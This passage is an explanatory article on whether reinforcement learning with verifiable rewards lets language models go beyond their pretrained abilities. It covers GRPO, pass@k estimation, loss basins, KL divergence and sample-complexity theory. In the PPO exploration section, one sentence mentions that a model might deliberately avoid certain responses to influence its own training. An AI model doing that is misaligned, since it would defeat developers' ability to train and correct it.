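# Can reinforcement learning move a language model beyond what pretraining made likely?

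## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and how success is measured

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training raises the probability of the kinds of attempt that succeed. A model might solve a mathematics problem about once in a thousand attempts before reinforcement learning and nine times in ten after it. It may have learned something new, or it may have been able to solve the problem all along and now does so reliably. Researchers have argued since 2025 over which description fits, and the answer depends a good deal on how one counts successes.

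### From predicting text to producing answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During pretraining, the developer runs real text through the model and adjusts its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This is called next-token prediction. Nobody marks the text as right or wrong at this stage, so the model is trained to predict the text of a faulty proof just as it is for a sound one. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

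To get a response out of the model, one draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $T$ for the number of tokens in the response and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Products like this shrink fast. A solution of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.99, comes out word for word only about 7 times in 1,000. But most problems have a great many correct write-ups, and the model's success rate is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. "Once in a thousand" is a statement about that sum.

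*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a language model in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt together with the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is whatever assigns probabilities to actions. The policy is therefore the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses.

Many developers do supervised fine-tuning between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They collect example responses from people or another model and continue next-token prediction on those. A reinforcement learning run can begin from a fine-tuned model or directly from a base model. The model at the beginning of the run is the starting model, and what reinforcement learning added is the difference between the starting model and the trained one.

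### Sample, check, update

The dispute is mostly about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the reward. The model samples several responses to a problem, and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known answer or by running code against tests. Training then updates the weights to make the responses that passed more likely and those that failed less likely. The updated model produces the next round of samples.

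*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a large reinforcement learning run that produced the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company started from a base model with no supervised fine-tuning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 sampled responses per question, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to putting the working and the answer inside the prescribed tags, and it did not depend on how the model reasoned.

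Formally, training looks for weights that make the expected reward as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training problems and $r(x,y)$ is 1 if response $y$ passes the check and 0 if it fails. Rewards can also be given for single tokens or steps, but Pan and colleagues show that the objective reduces to this form when the only reward comes at the end of the response. Because the reward is 0 or 1, $J$ is the model's success rate on a single attempt, averaged over the training problems, and this is the quantity RLVR pushes up. Learning a second correct method for a problem the model already solves every time does not increase $J$.

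Reinforcement learning updates a model's weights in much the same way as supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier report on a model for mathematics, writes both methods as one formula. Each method computes the change to the weights that would make a text's tokens more probable, then multiplies that change by a coefficient. Supervised fine-tuning takes the text from a fixed collection, and its coefficient is always 1. Reinforcement learning uses text generated by the model being trained, and its coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative. Training on the model's own current samples is called on-policy.

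Training on samples from the current model can improve results. The DeepSeekMath team compared two versions of a simpler method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. One version drew all the answers from the initial model, and the other drew them from the model as it changed during training. The two did about equally well early in training, but the second was clearly better later. According to the team, the changing model at first resembles the original, so its samples differ little, but the differences grow as training continues.

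The coefficient in the most common RLVR algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, comes from comparing each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model samples eight responses and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the convention for the standard deviation matters a little. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root gives +1.62 and −0.54. Every token of a response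 receives the same advantage, so if the final answer is correct, training reinforces a mistake the model made along the way as much as the later correction.

A correct response is reinforced more strongly when fewer responses in its group are correct. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65; if four are correct, each gets +1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this bias to dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions where nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong.

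If all eight responses are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *RePO* (2025) lists this as a limitation of GRPO on tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. For the problem from the opening, with a success rate of 0.001, eight samples include a correct one only 0.8% of the time, so more than 99 groups in 100 would give the model no signal.

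The full GRPO objective has two more parts. The first limits how much an update can raise the objective by moving a token's probability far from its value when the model produced the sample. The second, which some developers leave out, is a KL penalty that lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a reference model.

### Counting successes with pass@k

A benchmark score is usually the share of problems a model gets right on one attempt. The opening problem would count as almost entirely unsolved before training and mostly solved after it. Testing whether the starting model could solve it at all requires many attempts. The standard measure for this is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct.

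Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used this measure to test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs. On 164 hand-written programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, at least one sample passed the tests on 70.2% of the problems. The chance that a single sample passed varied widely between problems. It was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for the three that the team printed as examples.

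If a model's success rate on a problem is $p$ and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. For the opening problem, with $p = 0.001$ before training and $p = 0.9$ after it, this gives:

| Samples allowed (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 256 | 23% | almost 100% |
| 1,024 | 64% | almost 100% |
| 4,603 | 99% | almost 100% |

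The two models look very different at $k=1$ but nearly the same at a few thousand samples. Both comparisons are valid. The first measures what a user will get, and the second measures what the model can produce if someone is willing to sample and check thousands of responses.

In practice nobody knows $p$, so evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples. Drawing $k$ responses and looking for a success gives a noisy result. Putting the observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives one that is too low on average. The estimator of Chen and colleagues avoids the bias. For each problem, draw $n \geq k$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

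$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

then average over the problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ responses, out of the $n$ drawn, that contain no correct one. If 1 response in 1,024 is correct, a random selection of 256 includes it a quarter of the time, so the estimate of pass@256 is 25%.

The noise goes down only when $n$ is comfortably larger than $k$. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples and went no higher than $k=100$. When $n$ equals $k$, the formula reduces to the plain check, which returns 1 if any sample succeeded and 0 otherwise. With $n = k = 1{,}024$, the opening problem would count as solved in 64% of evaluations and unsolved in the rest, with no change in the model. This noise averages out over hundreds of problems, but it may not over the 30 problems of a typical mathematics competition set.

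The estimator also assumes that the samples are drawn independently from the model's output distribution, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states. That distribution depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. For one model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100, because more varied samples are more likely to include at least one success. A pass@k figure therefore applies to a model at a particular temperature, and the choice of temperature can change how two models compare.

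Success is also hard to interpret in mathematics, because the check usually covers only the final answer. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition often used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. On such a test, the success rate in the opening problem could mean that the model occasionally finds a valid solution, or it could come entirely from lucky guesses. A program that must pass a set of tests is much harder to get right by luck.

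### How the dispute began

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 refines its strategies through this training and "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". On the 2024 AIME it averaged 74% with one sample per problem, against 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI gave no score for the model from which o1 was trained, so the announcement didn't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an investor's podcast page, presented o1 as the most general merger so far of language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, a Go program that had found strong strategies by trial and error.

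In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* reported results for the same model before and after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in passages where the model re-examined its own work. The team called this an "aha moment" and the whole process "self-evolution". They had deliberately skipped supervised fine-tuning because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explores and that unrestricted reinforcement learning would better bring out "novel reasoning capabilities". In a review of 2025 that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) excerpted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly wrote that models trained this way "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning to humans.

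DeepSeekMath, the earlier report that introduced GRPO, had already given a more modest account of what reinforcement learning does. It compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on two mathematics benchmarks. Training improved the score when the most common of several sampled answers counted as the model's answer, but it did not improve pass@k. The team concluded that reinforcement learning seemed to bring forward correct responses the model could already give, rather than strengthen its fundamental capabilities. They also suspected that their set-up had limited the gains, since they had trained only on questions from the fine-tuning data and used a simple sampling method.

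In April 2025 a group led from Tsinghua University turned that observation into a general challenge to the belief that RLVR leads language models to new strategies, as reinforcement learning had done in Go and Atari video games. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that starting models overtook their trained versions on pass@k once $k$ was large.

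One side of the dispute holds that reinforcement learning can give a language model ways of solving problems that it lacked after pretraining. The other holds that RLVR, at least as developers now practise it, makes a model more likely to give correct responses it could already produce, and that the starting model sets the limit.

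## What "basin" and "local optimum" mean for a language model

Some people say that pretraining leaves a model in a basin, or at a local optimum, and that reinforcement learning cannot get it out, like a ball resting in a hollow. This is one way of claiming that the starting model sets the limit. The basin can be in the space of weights, of output distributions, or of strategies for solving a problem. People often confuse these and treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

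### Basins of weights

A loss measures how badly a model does, for instance at predicting text. Computing it for every possible setting of the weights would give a landscape, with the weights as coordinates and the loss as height. A basin is a low region of this landscape surrounded by higher ground. Researchers can't draw a landscape with billions of dimensions, so they plot slices of it. They start at weights $\theta$, pick a direction $\delta$, and compute the loss at $\theta + \alpha\delta$ as $\alpha$ grows.

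A common test for whether two models share a basin is linear mode connectivity. Move in a straight line from the weights of model A to those of model B,

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and compute the loss along the way. If it never rises noticeably above its values at the two ends, the models are linearly mode-connected. The midpoint of the line is the plain average of the two sets of weights, so averaging two fine-tuned models that pass the test gives a third that works about as well.

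In large models these basins look flat. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of three models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters in random directions and tested knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Scores stayed almost the same up to a certain distance and then collapsed. The effect grew with model size, and the scores of a model with half a billion parameters fell gradually, with no flat region. Results varied more when the weights moved in fine-tuning directions. Ten steps of training on harmful examples destroyed one model's safety behaviour but left its mathematics and coding scores intact, so a model can leave the basin for one ability and stay in the basin for another.

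The floor is flat when each answer is scored as right or wrong, but the landscape is smooth when measured by the probability the model gives to text. Chen, Wei and colleagues argue that the flatness is more than an effect of right-or-wrong scoring, because inside the flat region the model often words its solutions differently and still reaches the correct answer.

Basins also widen early in pretraining. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the curvature of the prediction loss in models of 93 and 170 million parameters, far smaller than most models developers use. The curvature was very high after the first update, then fell sharply, and slices of the loss in a random direction became wider. Later in training, small batches (less text per update) gave wider basins, while large batches gave deeper ones.

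Some researchers informally hold that after enough pretraining, fine-tuning with a small learning rate (the size of each weight update) can never move a model out of its basin. A very large learning rate can, even if it does so merely by destroying what the model learned in pretraining. Simple arithmetic partly supports this view. In a basin with curvature $\lambda$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta$ is larger than $2/\lambda$, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than the last. Zhou and colleagues derive the corresponding limit for the kind of optimizer used in practice. A model in a flatter basin needs a larger learning rate to leave it.

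But this argument assumes that training keeps minimizing the same loss. Reinforcement learning maximizes reward instead, so a rise in the pretraining loss does not push the weights back, and enough small steps in one direction could take the model out of the basin. The informal claim is therefore a guess about how fine-tuning usually behaves, and the weight changes that reinforcement learning makes are better evidence.

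### How reinforcement learning changes the weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten published models before and after reinforcement learning, covering seven algorithms, including some that learn from fixed sets of preferred and rejected responses. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, despite its long training run. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. When the researchers repeated two of the reinforcement learning runs and trained only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same models, with scores as good or slightly better.

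The changes were small in number, but they reached nearly every weight matrix and, within a matrix, spanned almost all the available dimensions. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping (a cap on update size) barely affected the share of weights left unchanged, which was 68.8% without them and 69.8% with them. The source of the training text mattered much more. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged.

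Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Reinforcement learning appears to change most weights, but by very little. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a number format with about two to three significant digits, so a weight of 0.5 has to move by about 0.002 before its stored value changes. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025, *RL's Razor*) repeated their training in a more precise format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. A 2026 analysis, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that most weights receive gradients and that the number of stored values that change depends mainly on the learning rate. GRPO became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, so developers stay in the range where rounding hides most updates.

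The changes do follow a pattern, though. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test for unchanged weights and found that 36% to 92% were unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. A weight matrix stretches some directions of its input far more than others, and the most stretched are its principal directions. RLVR barely rotated these directions, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them considerably more. RLVR also changed the weights associated with them less often than chance would predict. Five RLVR runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, tended to change the same weights. In the layer the team reports, the overlap between runs was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

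*Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared two reinforcement learning models layer by layer and found their updates nearly orthogonal, meaning that their directions have almost nothing in common. This is consistent with the previous finding, since two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions. The two models can also sit in the same basin, because a wide, flat basin has room for many unrelated directions. Together, these studies fit the idea that reinforcement learning usually stays in the starting model's basin of weights, but counting changed weights does not test linear mode connectivity.

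### Staying close in outputs

The second kind of basin is a region of output distributions close to the starting model's. The usual measure of closeness is KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\ln \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one. It is zero when both give every response the same probability.

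Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their scores on six unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised models' scores fell considerably. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted the loss of old abilities with an $R^2$ of 0.71 (1 would be perfect prediction).

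To run many more variations, they trained a small network to label handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even digit was an acceptable label for an even number. The $R^2$ in this setting was 0.96. They also computed the perfectly correct labelling closest to the network's original outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that forgetting depends on which distribution the model ends up with, and that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting because it tends to end up close to the original distribution.

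Their explanation is that on-policy training reweights what the model already samples. If the starting model gives response $y$ probability $p(y)$ and succeeds with total probability $P$, the closest policy that always succeeds is

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\, r(y)}{P}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \ln\frac{1}{P}.$$

This policy drops all the failures and scales up the probability of every success by the same factor. The distance is 0.69 for a problem the model solves half the time and 6.9 for the problem it solves once in a thousand attempts. A correct response that had probability zero under the starting model still has probability zero.

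Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting model, but only if every mixture of two available policies is also available. The policies a neural network can represent do not generally meet that condition. The proof also uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting. The theorem explains why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model, but it doesn't limit how far training can move it. Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the outputs can change in one small update, but these changes can add up over a run of 10,400 updates.

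Three papers from 2026 complicate the link between distance and forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* measured distance differently and found two trained models that had drifted almost equally far (0.01093 and 0.01092), yet one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. The experiment was small, and its reinforcement learning run improved the target score by only 2.4 points, so the result is more a reason for caution than a refutation. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* proves a bound on forgetting in terms of KL divergence measured on the old task's text, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task because a language model has too many old tasks to measure. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, a theoretical paper, finds that reinforcement learning barely disturbs old behaviour when old and new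 behaviour hardly overlap, but it assumes a training target that explicitly includes the old behaviour.

### Local optima and plateaus

The third meaning concerns reward. A strategy is a local optimum if no small change to it raises the expected reward, even though a better strategy exists farther away.

Suppose a model solves geometry problems with coordinates and succeeds 60% of the time. It could instead look for a clever construction, which would work 90% of the time after practice but now works only 20% of the time. If it uses constructions in a share $q$ of its attempts and they succeed at rate $s$, its expected reward is

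$$J = 0.6\,(1-q) + s\,q.$$

At $q=0$ and $s=0.2$, trying constructions more often lowers $J$, and getting better at them changes nothing because the model never uses them. Even at $q=0.01$, the gradient pushes $q$ down forty times as hard as it pushes $s$ up. The model would have to keep using constructions, even though they lower $J$, until $s$ passed 0.6.

On a plateau, by contrast, an uphill path exists but is almost level. If a model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, any increase in the probability of a correct response raises the expected reward, so the model is not at a local optimum. But the gradient is close to zero because the model almost never samples a success. More samples would eventually reveal the slope, whereas at a local optimum they would only confirm that every nearby change lowers the expected reward.

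Whether a strategy is a local optimum depends on what counts as a small change. If training could adjust the probability of each complete response separately, reward alone would not create local optima that trap the model, because moving probability from any failing response to any passing one raises $J$. Traps appear because training adjusts weights, and each weight affects many responses. In the geometry example, good and bad constructions may begin with the same words, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely.

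An observer cannot tell from a stalled score which situation the model is in, and it may be in neither. In the pretraining runs of Zhou and colleagues, for example, the loss stalled when the learning rate rose too fast, because steps near the stability limit made almost no progress.

### Two hard cases

A very small change to a model's weights can alter its behaviour substantially. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by adjusting only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all. The model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The size of the gain is unclear because they report the untrained model's score as 76% in the text and 88.2% in the results table. On the harder MATH500 benchmark, the score rose from 64.6% to 74.6%, compared with 78.2% when all 7.6 billion weights could change.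 Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge may already be in the model, and that training changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

Changing the 13 numbers moves many weights, because fixed random matrices spread their effect across the network, but the weights can move only in a few coordinated ways. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested changes that are small in plain distance. They searched for the direction in which scores fall fastest, and at the shortest distance they plotted, every ability they tested was already gone. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied a few attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, which had become active during GRPO. Halving these heads' output in the original model cut its score on the 2024 AIME from 13.3% to 3.3% and raised its score on MATH from 56% to 63%. The AIME drop is only from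 four problems solved to one, but a short distance in weights clearly does not guarantee similar behaviour.

The reverse case is a large weight change with no effect. An attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix $W_V$ and later by an output matrix $W_O$, with only a weighted average over tokens in between. Rotating the first matrix and undoing the rotation in the second leaves the result exactly as it was:

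$$(W_O R^{\top})(R\,W_V) = W_O W_V.$$

Zhu and colleagues used changes of this kind to test their explanation of which weights training updates. They scrambled two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model without altering what it computes, then trained it. In those two layers, the updated weights overlapped with those updated in an ordinary run only as much as expected by chance. In the other layers, the overlap stayed high. So which weights training updates depends on how pretraining arranged them, even when another arrangement gives the same outputs.

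The simplest version is to flip the sign of every weight in both matrices, in every attention head. The two minus signs cancel, so the model gives every response the same probability and earns the same reward. But halfway along the straight line between the original and the flipped model, all these weights are zero and attention contributes nothing. The two models therefore badly fail the test of linear mode connectivity, which puts them in different basins of weights even though they behave identically.

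The same mismatch occurs in ordinary training, though it is milder. In Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment, measures of weight change predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of only 0.34 to 0.58.

### Which basin the dispute is about

The dispute about capability concerns a model's outputs. Yue and colleagues compared models by pass@k, which is calculated from outputs regardless of how far the weights moved. Evidence that reinforcement learning changes the weights very little therefore doesn't show whether it adds abilities, and neither would evidence of a large change.

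KL divergence is a better measure but still not the right one. A change of style that adds 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 500-token response. That is more than the 6.9 nats needed to raise a success rate from one in a thousand to certainty, yet it may not help the model solve any new problems. The dispute is about whether the trained model gives correct responses that its starting model would not have given in any practical number of attempts. Local optima and plateaus are possible reasons why training might fail to find such responses.

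## Why a model trained on its own samples rarely finds what it rarely says

How fast training moves a model to a better strategy depends heavily on how often the model already uses that strategy. This follows from the gradient of the expected reward and can be seen in a simplified model that chooses among a few strategies.

### The push on a rare strategy

Suppose the model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and strategy $i$ succeeds at rate $r_i$. Each strategy has a score $\theta_i$ that training can adjust separately. A softmax, the same function that language models use to choose tokens, turns the scores into probabilities:

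$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}, \qquad J = \sum_j p_j r_j.$$

A small increase in $\theta_i$ raises $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other $p_j$ at the rate $p_i p_j$. Adding up the effects on the expected reward $J$ gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i(1-p_i)\,r_i - \sum_{j \neq i} p_i p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i - J).$$

So the push on a strategy is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. A strategy that is far better than average can still get almost no push if the model almost never uses it.

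A model might have a familiar strategy that succeeds 60% of the time and a rare one, used with probability 0.0001, that always succeeds. The average reward is then 0.60004. The push on the rare strategy is its probability times its reward above that average, 0.0001 × 0.39996, or about 0.00004. If the model used each strategy half the time, the push would be 0.1, or 2,500 times as strong. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, the rare strategy needs about 12,500 steps to reach a probability of one half, and about half of those steps are spent getting from 0.0001 to 0.0002. A strategy that started at 0.01 would need only about 135 steps. The model is on a plateau rather than at a local optimum, because every step raises the average reward.

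Real training has to estimate the gradient from samples, which makes progress uneven. With groups of 16 responses, the size used in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run, the rare strategy appears in about one group in 625. When it appears, about nine of the other fifteen responses also succeed, and GRPO gives every correct response the same advantage, here about +0.77, so a single group can't show that the rare strategy is better. That becomes apparent only over many appearances, because the rare strategy succeeds every time.

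If the problem is harder and the familiar strategy always fails, every response fails in 624 out of 625 groups, and GRPO gets no signal from them. The single success in the remaining group gives a strong signal, with an advantage of about +3.87, but it would take a long time to appear.

### The sampling argument

These calculations are the core of the case that on-policy training cannot take a model beyond its starting model. Written out as premises, the sampling argument is:

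1. Updates act directly only on responses that the model sampled.
2. The model does not sample responses whose probability is far below one divided by the number of samples drawn.
3. Reinforcing the sampled responses does not raise the probability of correct responses that the model did not sample.

Training therefore stays within what the starting model already samples.

The first premise describes on-policy training, and it holds exactly in the simplified model. GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so the score of a strategy that is absent from the group doesn't change. Its probability changes only because the probabilities must sum to one. The second premise is arithmetic, since a response with probability one in a million appears in about one of every 62,500 groups of 16. The third is a claim about how learning generalizes, and it needs much more support than the other two.

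A softmax gives every response a nonzero probability, so the argument is about practical limits. Several groups of theorists have tried to work out how many samples it would take to pass them.

### When rewards hardly vary

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of the small push. For a prompt $x$ with expected reward $V$, the gradient satisfies

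$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma \cdot \mathrm{STD}[r]^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the length of the response in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the weights affect the model's scores for the next token, and $\mathrm{STD}[r]$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses. If nearly all the responses earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, whether that reward is terrible or merely mediocre.

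They looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts on which the reward was low and hardly varied. In one of these datasets, the task is to describe a table in a sentence. The pretrained model often just continued the input text, so its responses were all about equally bad. Reinforcement learning changed the reward on these prompts less than on others. On the two datasets with the most such prompts, the correlation between how much the reward varied initially and how much it changed in training was 0.48 and 0.46. With supervised fine-tuning on the same datasets, the correlation was 0.05 and 0.16.

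To test whether a shortage of lucky samples explained this result, Razin and colleagues also built tasks that needed no sampling. They trained small networks to spread their predictions over several labels for each image or sentence pair, then rewarded a single label. For some examples, the network had learned not to give that label. There were so few labels that they could compute the gradient exactly. Supervised fine-tuning fitted those examples quickly, but reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on them in a reasonable time, so more samples alone would not fix the problem. In a linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs only about $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$. For a rare success, $\mathrm{STD}^2$ is proportional to its probability, which matches the 12,500 steps in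 the example above.

A little supervised fine-tuning did help. On one of the affected datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the labelled examples for 40% of the usual steps let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it got after the full supervised phase. Raising the learning rate, raising the temperature or adding an entropy bonus did not help.

The models in these experiments are small and old, and current base models are much less likely to ignore a question. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which Razin and colleagues did not test. But in the harder version of the example, the division makes the average push on the rare strategy only about four times as strong.

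### How many samples any method needs

Methods such as PPO, an older relative of GRPO, explore passively. They sample responses the current model is likely to produce and have no mechanism for seeking out new ones. (A model might also deliberately avoid certain responses to influence its training, but that is a separate issue.) Another method might actively look for unusual responses. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) asked how much more efficient that could make training.

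They count two costs separately, the responses a method generates and the rewards it requests. The base model enters through its coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi^\star$ is the best policy once the objective includes a KL penalty. Roughly, this is the number of responses one has to draw from the starting model before a good one turns up by chance. If the best policy nearly always gives a response that the starting model gives once in a thousand attempts, the coefficient is about 1,000.

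Seeking novelty can reduce the number of rewards a method needs. A passive method may need a number proportional to the coverage coefficient, while the number needed by the best exploration methods depends on the complexity of the model and the accuracy required, however poor the coverage is. But Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method in their framework must still generate a number of responses at least proportional to the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling set by the KL penalty and the size of the model. The only exception is a method that requests rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses. The result holds even if the method is allowed to sample from every policy that the weights can express.

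The proof uses a case with one good response hidden among a vast number of bad ones. To find it, a method can either search for weights that make it likely, which takes time that grows exponentially with the number of weights, or keep drawing from the starting model until it appears. The paper also gives an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to the minimum number of both draws and reward requests. It draws many responses from the starting model but requests rewards only for those that differ enough from the ones it has already checked.

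That saving matters most when checking responses takes a lot of work, as when people judge them. In RLVR, checking a final answer takes very little compute. Most of the compute goes to generating responses, and no method in the framework can avoid that computation when coverage is poor.

### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) calculates the resources needed to train a model that produces a response of $N$ tokens, each chosen from $k$ possibilities. The central quantity is the likelihood $\alpha$, the probability that the base model gives the correct response to a prompt.

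For prompts with likelihood at least $\alpha$, a variant of policy gradient can raise the probability of the correct response to $1-\varepsilon$ with about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

reward queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\gamma$ is a margin that measures how clearly the model's features separate the right next token from the wrong ones. The cost grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so a correct response that is ten times rarer costs up to ten times as much. Training is affordable as long as $\alpha$ shrinks no faster than a fixed power of the length $N$, and the paper calls such prompts on-support.

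A model that picks each of $N$ tokens at random from $k$ possible tokens gives the correct response with probability $k^{-N}$. If the base model does no better than that on a prompt, the prompt is off-support, and the number of queries needed can grow like $k^N$. With $k = 32$ and $N = 128$, $k^N$ has 193 digits.

A real set of prompts contains both kinds. To describe the mixture, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile,

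$$Q(\varepsilon) = \sup\{\alpha : \Pr_x[\,q(y^*(x) \mid x) \le \alpha\,] \le \varepsilon\},$$

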